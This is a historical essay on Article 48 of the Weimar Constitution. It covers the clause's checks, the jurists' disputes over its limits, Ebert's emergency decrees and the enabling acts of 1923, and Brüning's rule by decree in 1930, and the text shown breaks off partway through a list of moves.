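# Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution: how emergency decrees became ordinary government, and who should declare an emergency

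## What Article 48 said and how its checks were meant to work

Article 48 was the emergency clause of the constitution that Germany adopted in 1919, nine months after its defeat in the First World War and the fall of the Kaiser. It allowed the Reich president, the head of state, to take emergency measures, call in the army and suspend seven basic rights without first asking the Reichstag, the national parliament. Two presidents used it many times between 1919 and 1933, at first against armed risings and then to make ordinary economic law. In 1932 the president used it to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, and in February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor, to suspend civil liberties throughout the country.

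The constitution is usually called the Weimar Constitution after the town where the National Assembly wrote it because Berlin was too unsettled. Voters elected the Reichstag by proportional representation for four-year terms and the Reich president directly for seven-year terms. The president appointed the chancellor, who needed the Reichstag's confidence to govern. Member states of the Reich (the national level), such as Prussia, Saxony and Bavaria, were called Länder (singular Land) and had their own parliaments and governments. Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, was the first Reich president. The National Assembly chose him, and he held office until he died in 1925. Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal who distrusted parliamentary government, won the election to succeed him.

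### The military emergency law before 1919

Germany already had emergency law when the assembly met, and it put soldiers in charge. Under Article 68 of the imperial constitution of 1871, the Kaiser could declare a state of siege where public safety was in danger, and a Prussian statute of 1851 supplied the details. The last such state of siege began on 31 July 1914 and ended with the revolution of November 1918. *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* (Stibbe 2024) describes how the Kaiser handed police and censorship powers to the deputy commanding generals of the army districts. They could give orders to civilian officials and override freedom of assembly, the protection of the home and the right not to be imprisoned without trial. The Kaiser needed neither a minister's signature nor a vote to grant these powers, and the generals answered only to him, not to the general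 staff. The Reichstag pressed for a complaints procedure in 1916 and got one, but it was headed by another officer, the Prussian minister of war.

Hugo Preuss, a liberal lawyer who ran the interior ministry in the republic's first months, wrote the early drafts of the new constitution, or at least coordinated their wording, as Lehnert (2023) more cautiously puts it. Endo (2024), in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung*, follows what Preuss wrote about the article in 1923 and 1925. Preuss saw the transfer of executive power to military commanders as the core of the siege law, and he thought the war had shown that such a rule could not be kept. But he still wanted the government to be as free to act as possible, because civil war threatened at home and there was a crisis over the Versailles peace treaty.

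Preuss held that the article also replaced a second imperial instrument, the right to issue emergency decrees, which let a government make provisional law, but only while parliament was not sitting. Article 48 had no such condition, so a president could act under it while the Reichstag was in session. Preuss insisted instead that the power existed only to restore public safety and order, not to relieve every kind of public distress.

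A decisive majority of the assembly wanted a modern replacement for the siege law, as did Social Democrats such as Wolfgang Heine and Carl Severing, who had strongly opposed the old one. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, the provision was meant to let a strong executive act in a crisis without going through the slower legislative process. In October 1919 Chancellor Gustav Bauer confirmed that the old siege laws had expired and that Article 48 was now the only legal basis for extraordinary measures to maintain public order.

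### The five paragraphs

The whole article takes up less than a page in the translation published by the Constitute Project (1919). Under paragraph 1, if a Land failed to fulfil its duties under the constitution or a national statute, the Reich president could use armed force to make it comply. He could do this without going to court first, and even if public order was not at risk. The committee's draft put this power in a separate article. The assembly merged it with the emergency power only at the third reading, and Preuss did not think the merger was an improvement.

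Paragraph 2 is what people usually mean by Article 48. If public safety and order were "seriously disturbed or threatened", the president could take "the necessary measures" to restore them and use the army if need be. A threat was enough. The constitution contained no definition of a serious threat or a necessary measure. For the same purpose the president could suspend, in whole or in part, seven basic rights:

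- personal liberty (Article 114)
- the inviolability of the home (115)
- the secrecy of post, telegraph and telephone (117)
- freedom of expression (118)
- freedom of assembly (123)
- freedom of association (124)
- property (153)

The suspension had to be temporary, but the paragraph set no number of days.

Lawyers soon disagreed about the purpose of the list. Preuss's draft of 3 January 1919 had no list; a committee of the states added it. The prevailing view treated it as a limit, so that the president could interfere with those seven rights but no other part of the constitution. Carl Schmitt, a conservative jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, at first found the paragraph contradictory. He wrote in 1921 that it was senseless to let a president gas cities and then specifically assure him that he could permit newspaper bans. By 1924 he had come to explain the paragraph by distinguishing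 between suspending a provision and disregarding it. The president could suspend only the seven listed articles, which meant making them generally inoperative for a time. Under his general power to take measures, however, he could disregard other provisions in a particular case while leaving them formally in force.

This reading won little support when Schmitt presented it to the German teachers of constitutional law at Jena in 1924. Preuss had come close to it in 1923, but by 1925 he stressed that the president could neither repeal nor suspend any article outside the list. The dispute decided whether paragraph 2 had any outer limit besides the president's own judgement of what was necessary.

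A related question was whether a "measure" could be a law. In 1921 Schmitt said that measures were practical acts, such as sending troops, and never legislation. In 1924 he accepted decrees as measures if they responded to a concrete situation, but he still denied that the president had a general right to make provisional law. Preuss denied it too, and in 1925 he sharply criticised how governments had used decrees since 1923. Contrary to both men's views, the decrees that presidents issued under paragraph 2, usually called emergency decrees, came to have the force of statutes.

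The main check was in paragraph 3. The president had to inform the Reichstag immediately of everything he did under paragraphs 1 and 2, and he had to revoke any measure if the Reichstag demanded it by a simple majority. But a decree needed no approval to stay in force and had no fixed end date, so it was up to the Reichstag to object.

The Reichstag had worked with a rule of this kind before. On 4 August 1914 it delegated its power over economic legislation to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represented the German princes and city-states, on condition that the Bundesrat report each measure and rescind it if the Reichstag asked. By December 1915 there were around 250 economic decrees, and Stibbe found that the Reichstag very rarely asked for one to be rescinded. Its members complained more often that the decrees came too slowly. This is limited evidence about peacetime, since the wartime majority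 broadly wanted what the Bundesrat was doing. Still, the men who wrote paragraph 3 had recently seen the Reichstag hardly use its right of annulment for four years.

Paragraph 4 let a Land government take temporary measures of the same sort as the president's on its own territory when delay was dangerous. It had to revoke them if either the president or the Reichstag asked. Two delegates, Clemens von Delbrück and Konrad Beyerle, proposed this when uprisings and strikes had more or less cut Weimar off from the outside world, and they had in mind a national government that could not be reached. Bavaria's government used the paragraph in 1922 to resist a national law, and by 1925 Preuss wanted it removed from the constitution.

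Paragraph 5 left the details to a national statute, which the Reichstag never passed. The statute would have defined what a president could do, under what conditions and with what legal effects. Schmitt argued in 1924 that the assembly had relied on this statute, more than on the list of rights, to answer worries about such a wide power. The wide wording of paragraph 2 was a stopgap pending the statute, and Schmitt warned that if the stopgap became permanent, the constitution's other controls would lose their meaning.

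In 1923, Preuss saw no hurry to pass a statute on Article 48. He held that the president could use the article without one, and he expected a statute to restrict a power that the republic still needed in full. The teachers of law at Jena agreed with Schmitt that the statute was urgently needed, whatever they thought of his other views. In May 1925, a few weeks after Hindenburg's election, Preuss also called for it urgently, saying that experience had shown exactly which abuses it had to stop. He died that October. The statute was never passed, probably because the government already had its powers and a statute could only have taken some of them away.

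### The articles around it

Article 48 contained only part of its own machinery. The rest was in other articles, which the Constitute Project text also includes.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 19 | The Staatsgerichtshof, the court for constitutional disputes, decides conflicts between the Reich and a Land if one side applies to it. The president executes its judgments. |
| 23 | A new Reichstag meets by the thirtieth day after its election. |
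| 25 | The president can dissolve the Reichstag, but "only once upon the same ground". The election follows by the sixtieth day. |
| 35 | A standing committee guards the Reichstag's rights between sessions and after its term ends. It has the powers of a committee of inquiry. |
| 43 | The Reichstag can, by two-thirds, ask the voters to remove the president. If they refuse, he counts as re-elected and the Reichstag is at an end. |
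| 50 | Every presidential order needs the signature of the chancellor or the competent minister (the countersignature), who thereby takes responsibility for it. |
| 53 | The president appoints and dismisses the chancellor, and the ministers on the chancellor's proposal. |
| 54 | Chancellor and ministers need the Reichstag's confidence and must resign if it expressly withdraws it. |
| 59 | The Reichstag can impeach the president, chancellor or ministers before the Staatsgerichtshof. One hundred members must sign, and the vote needs the majority for a constitutional amendment. |

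Together these rules gave the Reichstag two ways to stop a decree. A decree was void without a countersignature, and the chancellor who signed it became answerable for it, so the Reichstag could force him out under Article 54. It could also leave him in office and demand the end of the decree under paragraph 3 of Article 48. Both routes needed only an ordinary majority, and neither required a court ruling. The Reichstag could also impeach a president who broke the law. Preuss relied on these checks when he defended the article in 1923. He argued that the president acted under full legal responsibility and under the Reichstag's control, so emergency rule was as constitutional a way of governing as any other.

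### Declaring, wielding, ending and reviewing

Any rule for emergencies has to assign four functions: deciding that an emergency exists (the declarer's role), using the extra powers (the wielder's role), ending those powers, and reviewing whether the finding and the measures were lawful. A constitution can give each function to a different body or several to the same one.

Under Weimar, the Reich president both decided whether there was an emergency and used the emergency powers, with a minister's signature beside his own. The Kaiser had had to declare a state of siege before his generals could take over, but Preuss was explicit that the new article let the president legally act at any time in case of danger, without first proclaiming a state of emergency. Issuing a decree implied the finding that public safety was under threat, so neither the Reichstag nor a court could examine that claim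 before the measures began. There was also no general state of emergency that anyone could later declare over, so the Reichstag could only challenge the measures one by one.

The president could withdraw an emergency decree at any time, and the Reichstag could annul one by simple majority. The constitution provided little review of these decrees. Article 48 gave no court the task of checking whether a threat was real. The Staatsgerichtshof could hear a Land's complaint about the Reich's actions against it, but under Article 19 the president was responsible for carrying out the judgment. To impeach the president or start a recall vote, the Reichstag needed a two-thirds majority, as it did to amend the constitution. If the president won the recall vote, he stayed in office and the Reichstag's members lost their seats.

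The more serious problem was that the president had power over both the chancellor and the Reichstag, which were supposed to restrain him. If a chancellor refused to countersign a decree, the president could dismiss him and appoint one who would, and Article 54 did not require the new chancellor to win a vote before taking office. The framers had designed the presidency as a counterweight to parliament, as the Deutsches Historisches Museum explains, and the president could dissolve the Reichstag before it passed a vote of no confidence. He could do the same before it voted to annul a decree.

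Articles 23 and 25 allowed up to sixty days between a dissolution and the election, and thirty more before the first sitting, so there could be no Reichstag for up to ninety days. The standing committee under Article 35 remained, but Schmitt pointed out in 1924 that it could neither bring down a chancellor nor demand the end of a decree, and that a president who had dissolved the Reichstag therefore held a quite extraordinary power. He maintained, however, that a president could not use Article 48 to put off the election or interfere with the vote, because the Reichstag was part of the minimum organisation that the article itself presupposed. Endo finds this hard to believe, given that Schmitt contributed to the emergency plan of 1932.

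On paper the gap was temporary, because the new Reichstag could annul any decree still in force and vote the chancellor out. But the president could dissolve that Reichstag too if he named a different ground, and Article 48 did not forbid him to reissue an annulled decree in the meantime. The government first used a dissolution to save a decree in July 1930, under Chancellor Heinrich Brüning.

Arnold Brecht was a judge and then a senior civil servant, and in 1932 he defended the constitution before the Staatsgerichtshof on Prussia's behalf. Dyzenhaus (1997), in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar*, draws on the analysis that Brecht published in American exile in 1944. Brecht thought it perhaps inevitable that a realistic constitution for post-war Germany should give a president broad emergency powers under parliamentary control. He saw the fault less in the breadth of the powers than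 in the possibility of using them without that control. Dyzenhaus explains that a president could do this by appointing the cabinet and dissolving parliament. He could then get a countersignature from ministers who lacked the Reichstag's confidence, because for the time being there was no Reichstag.

If Brecht was right, a shorter list of suspendable rights would have helped little. It would have helped more to forbid dissolution while emergency powers were in use, as the French constitution of 1958 does, or to let the standing committee annul decrees between elections. His diagnosis seems correct about the article's text, but it separates the breadth of the power from control over it more sharply than the article did. The statute that paragraph 5 promised would have narrowed the power and given a court, or a doubtful minister, some definition of an emergency to hold the president to. Parliamentary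 control also needs a majority willing to use it, and where the Reichstag had none, an emergency decree stayed in force even without a dissolution.

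## Emergency powers under President Ebert, 1919 to 1924

Friedrich Ebert used emergency powers more than a hundred times in six years, and the republic survived his presidency. Historians' totals differ because they count different things. Richard Evans gives 136 uses for Ebert's whole presidency. Stibbe gives about fifty decrees for 1919 and seventy more for 1920 to 1923. The 1919 figure includes decrees under a provisional law of 10 February, on which Ebert relied until the constitution took effect in August. Kurz (1992), in *Demokratische Diktatur?*, counts 104 from a list by the jurist Fritz Poetzsch-Heffter, excluding decrees that only repealed earlier ones.

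These totals are probably closer than they look. Adding the decrees of 1924 and early 1925 would bring Stibbe's 120 near Evans's 136, and Kurz's figure would rise if it included the repeals and the decrees from before August 1919. This is a guess, because Evans gives no breakdown of his total. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone, which would be close to half of Evans's 136.

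Counting the decrees shows little about how severe the measures were, because one decree might set a rule about foreign currency while another put a city under military control. Leipzig was under successive states of siege from 12 April 1919 to 17 March 1920.

### Civilian control from April 1920

The early decrees dealt mostly with armed risings, and at first they gave executive power to army commanders, much as the old siege law had done. In March 1920 this arrangement failed in two ways. When Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz tried to overthrow the government in Berlin, the army refused to defend it. A general strike defeated the coup. Armed workers then took control of much of the Ruhr, the coal and steel district in the west, and the government sent the same army against them. Some commanders set up special tribunals, which passed 205 death sentences.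 The army carried out 50, and Ebert commuted the rest.

On 6 April 1920 Chancellor Hermann Müller met the army minister, Otto Gessler, the interior minister, Erich Koch, and senior officers. They agreed, with Ebert's approval, that future decrees under Article 48 should leave executive power with the civil authorities. The army would step in only where the police needed support. The stated aim was to keep soldiers free of political responsibility.

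From then on the interior minister countersigned emergency decrees in place of the army minister, and civilian commissioners issued the local orders. When Communists rose in central Germany in March 1921, Carl Severing, the Prussian interior minister, suppressed them with police and only a few army units. But the rule of April 1920 was an agreement among ministers, not a statute, so Ebert could set it aside whenever he found a minister to sign, as he did in September 1923.

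### Decrees on currency, taxes and courts

While civilians were taking over the policing of risings, the government also began using Article 48 for other purposes. On 12 October 1922 Ebert used it to forbid speculation in foreign currencies, reasoning that the collapse of the mark endangered public order. A decree of October 1923 revalued unpaid taxes, which inflation would otherwise have wiped out. After nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in June 1922, Ebert also set up a special court for the protection of the republic by decree under the article. The Reichstag replaced that decree with a statute a month later. The largest court reform of these years, which abolished the old twelve-member jury in January 1924, rested on an enabling act, so it does not count as a use of Article 48.

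Ministers never agreed on what the article allowed. Carl Schmitt collected their statements for a lecture printed in *Der deutsche Föderalismus. Die Diktatur des Reichspräsidenten* (Anschütz, Bilfinger and colleagues 1924), the proceedings of a conference of constitutional lawyers at Jena. In October 1919 Chancellor Bauer said that, within the article, the president's powers were unlimited until the promised statute limited them. In March 1920 the justice minister, Eugen Schiffer, said that the president could legislate, but could set the constitution aside only where the list of seven rights allowed it. According to an apparently semi-official newspaper statement of 30 October 1923, the president had the right to repeal statutes, make new ones and take economic and financial measures. Schmitt remarked that perhaps no government has much interest in legal precision about a state of emergency.

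### The crisis of autumn 1923

By September 1923 French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr for eight months to collect reparations. The German government had supported workers there who refused to cooperate, largely with newly printed money, and the mark had become almost worthless. On 26 September Chancellor Gustav Stresemann, whose coalition reached from the Social Democrats to his own business-friendly party, called off the resistance. The Bavarian government responded by giving emergency powers to Gustav von Kahr, an ultra-conservative. There were rumours of Communist risings in Hamburg and central Germany.

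Ebert declared a military state of emergency for the whole Reich the same day and gave executive power to Gessler. According to Stibbe, this was the only departure from the agreement of 1920. Army commanders could now give orders to Land officials across Land borders. Schmitt noted that, as a result, a general in Stuttgart governed Thuringia and one in Stettin governed Hamburg.

In October Communists joined the Social Democratic governments of Saxony and Thuringia. Saxony was already in dispute with Berlin over a decree of 8 October that protected workers' jobs. Its government had issued the decree under paragraph 4 of Article 48, the emergency power of the Länder. A week later the Stresemann cabinet issued its own rules on plant closures and declared the Saxon ones void. The Saxon labour minister replied in the official gazette that only the government that had made the decree could repeal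 it.

On 29 October Ebert authorised the chancellor to replace Saxony's ministers and officials. Rudolf Heinze, Stresemann's commissioner, called on the ministers to resign and dismissed them when they refused. General Müller, the regional commander, forbade the Saxon parliament to meet until further notice. On 30 October Heinze announced that the national rules on plant closures had replaced the Saxon ones, which ended the dispute over closures as well. Gessler banned a Berlin newspaper after it called the operation a coup and a breach of the constitution.

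The army moved against Thuringia's government on 6 November. This operation went less far than the one in Saxony, although Stibbe describes both as removals of left-wing governments. The Communists left Thuringia's cabinet under pressure, but the Social Democratic minister-president, August Frölich, stayed in office and protested in the Reichstag on 22 November. Saxony had a new minister-president by then, also a Social Democrat, who spoke in the same debate.

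Ebert did nothing comparable in Bavaria, although the legal case there was stronger. Paragraph 1 covered only a Land that failed in its duties to the Reich, and Preuss argued at the time that Saxony had not failed in any, because its ministers had only declined to resign and the national government had no right to ask them to. Bavaria's government, by contrast, had taken command of the army division on its territory. The obstacle to acting there was the army, whose head, General Hans von Seeckt, twice told Severing that "Reichswehr would not fire on Reichswehr", meaning that his troops would not fight other troops who joined a right-wing coup.

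The Social Democrats left Stresemann's cabinet on 2 and 3 November because it would not treat Kahr as it had treated Saxony. Severing, however, told an interviewer in 1951 that he had lost sleep over the decision to send troops but had preferred them to a Prussian police action because the army did not belong to any one Land. He had also feared losing Saxony and Thuringia to the Communists.

On the night of 8 November Adolf Hitler tried to seize power in Munich. Ebert transferred executive power from Gessler to Seeckt, along with supreme command of the armed forces. This was a large risk, because for three years people around Seeckt had discussed using Article 48 to set up an army-backed dictatorship "by legal means". Bavarian police stopped Hitler's march the next day, but Seeckt kept his powers through the winter. He used them chiefly against the left, in central Germany and Hamburg, and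 the authorities held suspected Communists without trial.

Seeckt himself, not the cabinet, then asked for the emergency to end, and it ended on 28 February 1924. Severing was among the first to call for the release of everyone still in detention. Stibbe credits Seeckt with helping to preserve Ebert's authority in those weeks. The outcome supports Stibbe's view, but it depended heavily on Seeckt's choice. Ebert could revoke the decree and the Reichstag could demand its end, but neither had another army to enforce that if Seeckt refused.

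### The enabling acts of October and December 1923

During the same emergency, the cabinet also made law under enabling acts, which are statutes by which parliament hands lawmaking power to the cabinet. The National Assembly and the Reichstag had already passed six since 1919, and the Reichstag passed the two broadest in late 1923. Those two needed a two-thirds majority because they affected the constitution.

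| | Emergency decree | Act of 13 October 1923 | Act of 8 December 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Article 48, permanently | Reichstag, by two-thirds | Reichstag, by two-thirds |
| Who uses it | President, with a countersignature | Stresemann's cabinet | Wilhelm Marx's cabinet |
| Purpose | Restoring public safety and order | Finance, the economy and social policy, but not working hours or the funding of insurance and pensions | Relieving the distress of nation and Reich, with no such exceptions |
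| Constitutional limits | Seven rights open to suspension; further limits in dispute | Cabinet may depart from basic rights | No departure from the constitution |
| End of the power | None | A change of government or of its party make-up, at latest 31 March 1924 | 15 February 1924 |
| Decrees issued | 104 to 136 under Ebert | 45 | 68 |

Schneider (1953) singles out both acts as especially broad. The first lapsed after only three weeks because the Social Democrats left the cabinet. In that time the cabinet set up the Rentenbank, which issued a new stable currency, and cut the public payroll at national and Land level. According to Kurz, Article 48 was also part of the legal basis for the currency rescue.

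The December act added a requirement that the cabinet consult fifteen members of the Reichstag and a committee of the Reichsrat, the chamber of the Länder, in confidence before issuing a decree, though it did not need their agreement. An enabling bill that several parties had introduced in January 1923, printed in German History in Documents and Images' *Reichstagsdebatte über die Besetzung des Ruhrgebiets*, was stricter in that it required the Reichsrat's consent to every measure. The bill also required the cabinet to report its decrees to the Reichstag and withdraw them on demand, as paragraph 3 of Article 48 required of the president.

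Decrees could stay in force after the power to make them expired. Marx's cabinet used the December act to set aside the eight-hour working day, which unions and employers had agreed to in November 1918. The cabinet called the change temporary, but nobody reversed it.

The Social Democrats could have blocked the December act. They were in opposition, and the act no longer included the exceptions for working hours and pensions that had protected their voters, but most of their deputies voted for it. Eduard Bernstein, one of the party's oldest theorists, explained that the only alternative was to dissolve the Reichstag and govern under Article 48, with no Reichstag to influence economic measures for up to sixty days. Severing wanted the cabinet, which needed the Reichstag's toleration, to have its own powers to counterbalance the president and Seeckt. The parties in government also worried about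 Article 34, under which a fifth of the Reichstag could force a committee of inquiry and delay urgent business.

The far left and the nationalist right opposed the acts. Count Kuno von Westarp, a leader of the German National People's Party, said in October that he would rather endure more chaos, and then a dictatorship independent of parliament, than vote for a diktat of the republican parties. In 1927 Schmitt dismissed the acts as liberal hypocrisy. Stibbe takes this hostility as his best proof that the acts served parliament. It shows that contemporaries could distinguish lawmaking power temporarily delegated by the Reichstag from the dictatorship Westarp wanted. It is weaker evidence that delegating this power was safe, since Westarp could have been wrong about whom a later act would help.

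### The lawyers at Jena

The German teachers of constitutional law met at Jena on 14 and 15 April 1924, six weeks after the military emergency ended. The crisis had prevented them from meeting the previous autumn, as planned. Their chairman, Heinrich Triepel, complained in his opening speech that those in power had lately galloped over constitutional articles like a frightened horse over a pottery market.

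Schmitt gave the main lecture on Article 48 and Erwin Jacobi of Leipzig the second. Both argued that the president could depart from constitutional provisions outside the list of seven rights. Schmitt relied largely on the case of Saxony to defend his distinction between suspending a provision and disregarding it in a particular case. Heinze's dismissal of the ministers and the general's order to the parliament had encroached on the federal structure of the Reich. They had also affected Article 17, which guaranteed each Land a parliamentary government of its own. Neither the federal structure nor Article 17 was on the list, so anyone who read the list as a complete limit had to call the whole operation unconstitutional.

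Schmitt added that the intrusion could not be justified by saying Article 48 itself permitted it, because the reach of Article 48 was what was in dispute. He pointed out that German law already distinguished departing from basic rights from suspending them, since the October enabling act let the cabinet "depart" from them without suspending them. He also argued from grammar. The sentence with the list begins "for this purpose", which referred to the restoration of order. He read the list as limiting only suspension, one means to that end, and leaving the others open.

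Fourteen others spoke, and the great majority disagreed. They denied that there was any settled practice to argue from, and said that practice could not prove its own legality in any case. Schmitt had called paragraph 2 provisional, but they regarded it as a final rule that the promised statute would only make more precise. One speaker argued that if measures could override unlisted articles, as Schmitt held, a Land government could use paragraph 4 to dismantle almost the entire national constitution, and the president could do the same to the constitutions of the Länder. Another argument was that the article renewed the old state of siege in republican form, and that a state of siege strengthened the police against basic rights but did not suspend the organisation of the state.

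Schmitt's opponents were less convincing on Saxony. Some answered that Article 48 did contain an exception to the division of powers between Reich and Länder. They inferred it from the right to send troops, reasoning that a president who may use force may surely give orders, which is milder. But this exception is outside the article's list, and Schmitt had said they would need one of that kind. His reading fitted what Ebert had just done better than theirs did, but it left almost none of the limits on the president's power that theirs kept.

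The drafting history could not settle the matter. Caldwell (1997), in *Popular Sovereignty and the Crisis of German Constitutional Law*, finds that the National Assembly hardly discussed the article, because most delegates feared an all-powerful parliament more than a powerful president. The dispute was also about legal method. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) describes how Schmitt and Jacobi argued that the president could depart from the rules to save the constitution's "political substance". Their argument broke with legal positivism, the dominant school, which kept legal norms strictly separate from politics. Gerhard Anschütz, a positivist who wrote the standard commentary on the constitution, spoke in the discussion.

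Jacobi held that courts could not review whether a threat existed or whether a measure was necessary. One view in the discussion was that a judge could at least strike down an obvious abuse, meaning a measure that had no connection with its supposed purpose.

Jacobi also made the more practical proposal, that the statute promised in paragraph 5 should tie the severest powers to a formal declaration, available only in cases such as war or revolt. He sketched three grades, so that officials and citizens would know in advance what each one meant. The lightest would suspend basic rights, the second would add a civilian commissioner with executive power, and the third would replace the commissioner with a military commander and add special courts. Provisional lawmaking would be removed from Article 48 and get its own constitutional amendment. But Jacobi doubted that the time was right, since limits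 that a government could not keep to would do the law no good.

The interior ministry did draft a bill for the statute, which was to limit the president's powers, but by then Hindenburg was president. In November 1926 he objected that it would weaken his office, and the cabinet dropped the bill before it reached a vote in the Reichstag.

### Defence of parliament or precedent

Ebert's defenders think democrats kept the republic alive by using emergency powers in these years. Kurz thinks few dispute that Ebert aimed to preserve the constitution, and notes that historians have usually treated his decrees as a mere prelude to the later abuse. Stibbe goes further and believes that the enabling acts strengthened parliamentary government, because parliament granted the power, set its terms and got it back. He places the acts in a line from the wartime delegation of 1914 to West Germany's emergency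 laws of 1968.

The opposing reading treats 1923 as the precedent for what followed. Herbert Tingsten, a Swedish political theorist, warned in 1930 that laws granting full powers could outgrow their original purpose and shut parliament out. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Morsey, 1992) shows that the title of Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 took its phrase about the distress of people and Reich from the act of December 1923. The borrowed phrase proves that the drafters knew the older act and found its wording useful, but it does not make the two acts alike in substance. The 1923 act forbade any departure from the constitution.

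Stibbe's case is good for the enabling acts but much weaker for Article 48, which he regards as the greater danger because a president could use it without parliament's prior consent. The decrees left ministers in the habit of making tax and currency rules this way. The president had also removed a Land government without asking a court, and in 1932 Schmitt would defend the national government in court when it did the same to Prussia. While Ebert used these powers, a majority of the Reichstag, even two-thirds in a crisis, could still agree on what to do. Hindenburg inherited the powers and the precedents when he took office in May 1925, but the constitution did not guarantee him or his chancellors such a majority.

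## Government by decree under Brüning and Papen, 1930 to 1932

In the two years before July 1930, President Hindenburg issued one decree under Article 48, which only repealed four decrees from Ebert's time. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, the emergency powers entry in the Reichstag's index for 1928 to 1930, dates that decree to August 1928. By the end of 1932 Hindenburg had signed over a hundred more, most on taxes, banks, tariffs and other matters that the Reichstag would normally have handled by passing laws.

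The shift to government by decree began when the last majority government fell. Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat, had led a grand coalition since 1928, stretching from his own party to the business-friendly German People's Party. It broke up on 27 March 1930 in a dispute over unemployment insurance. Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März*, calls Müller's cabinet the last to take office by democratic parliamentary means and regards its coalition as the only one that the seats in the Reichstag allowed.

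Hindenburg had wanted for some time to replace Hermann Müller's coalition with a conservative cabinet that answered to him. He appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, asked him to leave out the Social Democrats, and promised to back him with Article 48. If Timm is right about the seats, leaving out the Social Democrats ruled out a majority from the start. Historians call the governments from Brüning's onwards presidential cabinets because they relied on the president's decrees rather than a Reichstag majority.

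### July 1930

On 3 July 1930 the cabinet asked the Reichstag for new taxes to close the budget deficit. Few people can have doubted that the alternative was dissolution and rule by decree. Deputies had discussed a dissolution as early as April, and the small Economic Party moved for an immediate one if the finance bill failed, according to the index digitised by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek. On 11 July the satirical magazine *Ulk* printed a cartoon about Brüning and Article 48, reproduced in the document collection GHDI. Its caption joked that he was not on top of the situation but hanging on it.

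The Reichstag rejected the bill on 16 July by 256 votes to 193, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930*. Brüning told the chamber that his government no longer attached any value to debating its budget bills, a statement the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek also lists. Hindenburg issued the measures the same day, slightly modified, as two decrees under Article 48. One covered the deficit, and the other was meant to rescue municipal finances.

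Brüning now needed votes against annulment, so he negotiated with Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the German National People's Party. *Auf des Messers Schneide!*, the lead story in the Social Democrats' newspaper *Vorwärts*, reported that the talks had failed but that Hugenberg's party had split, with a strong minority backing Count Westarp. Westarp had opposed the enabling act of October 1923.

On 18 July the Social Democrats moved to annul the decrees. The finance minister, Hermann Dietrich, asked whether the Germans were a heap of interest groups or a nation, and the Reichstag voted for annulment by 236 to 221. If eight deputies had changed sides, the decrees would have survived. According to DBNL's *Regering negeert Rijksdag*, a Dutch chronicle, Brüning then took from his bag Hindenburg's order dissolving the Reichstag.

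Eight days later Hindenburg reissued the measures in a much longer decree, which also put the whole 1930 budget into force, "subject to" its later adoption by statute. In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Notverordnung?*, an article from that September, the law professor Albert Hensel (1930) found no substantive legal difference between the new decree's first two parts and the decrees the Reichstag had rejected.

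Weltzien, a finance ministry official, explained the taxes in the pages directly after Hensel's. Public employees, from ministers to clergy, lost 2.5 per cent of their gross pay from September to the following March. Anyone who had earned more than 8,000 marks in 1929 paid a 5 per cent surcharge on that year's income tax, even if he had since lost the income. Unmarried people paid a further surcharge, as did widowed and divorced people whose marriages had been childless. Municipalities could levy a beer tax and a citizens' tax, and in some cases had to.

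The Reichstag's standing committee, the only part still at work, decided on 6 August that it had no power to lift the decree or declare it unconstitutional. In the election on 14 September, turnout rose from 74.6 to 81.4 per cent, according to the official statistics in *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 and the Communists from 54 to 77, while the Social Democrats fell from 153 to 143.

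### The case against decreeing a rejected bill

Some lawyers thought a budget deficit could never justify the use of Article 48, because paragraph 2 was meant to protect public safety and order. Arnold Freymuth, a senior Berlin judge, argued this in the *Berliner Tageblatt* on 31 July. An apparently official reply cited the currency decrees of 1923 and 1924 as precedents. Hensel found these weak, since the governments of 1923 had needed enabling acts as well, but he agreed with the government that a deficit could justify using the article. He took "order" to mean the working of the whole state, which a financial collapse would disturb even if the people it ruined bore their losses patiently.

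Hensel was more troubled that the Reichstag had already refused these measures. An emergency decree makes sense where parliament cannot act in time. In July 1930 the Reichstag was sitting, and it voted down the bill and, two days later, the decrees too. So nobody could claim on 26 July that it would have approved the measures had it still been sitting. Hensel added that the emergency was now partly the absence of a parliament, which the government itself had brought about. He doubted that the framers had thought of using the article against a parliament that failed to act. If they had, he wrote, they would have drafted the Reichstag's right of annulment differently.

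The next Reichstag could annul the decree, but this was only a partial remedy, because the decree was valid law until then and officials would lawfully collect the taxes for months. Annulment ended a decree without undoing what people had done under it. Hensel called the result a *fait accompli* that would bind the new Reichstag in practice.

He nevertheless judged the decree constitutional, provided one saw the president as a real counterweight to parliament, with his own mandate from the voters, and could trust him and his ministers to be loyal to the constitution. He saw no reason to doubt either Hindenburg or Brüning, but warned that under other political circumstances the case could become a "dangerous" precedent. The second condition is a weak safeguard because it depends on office-holders' intentions, and Hensel did not name anyone who could enforce it.

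There were doubts inside the government too. On 18 July, deputies discussed a memorandum on Article 48 that Curt Joël, the senior official of the justice ministry, had written for the cabinet. Hensel, who knew the memorandum only from the newspapers, believed that Joël questioned even a decree that a sitting Reichstag chose to tolerate. Archivportal-D also lists, among the chancellery's files, a 1930 opinion by a Professor Dorn on using Article 48 and dissolving the Reichstag, which suggests that officials were considering the two powers together.

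The statute promised in paragraph 5 might have settled some of this. The Reichstag had adopted a resolution about it between mid-June and mid-July, a few weeks before the crisis, again without result.

### Why a majority might not annul a decree

The events of July can be set out as a sequence of moves:

1. The Reichstag refuses a bill.
2. The president issues it as a decree.
3. The Reichstag annuls the decree or lets it stand.
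4. If the Reichstag annuls it, the president gives way or dissolves the Reichstag.
5. After a dissolution, he issues the decree again.
6. Voters elect a new Reichstag, which faces the choice in step 3.

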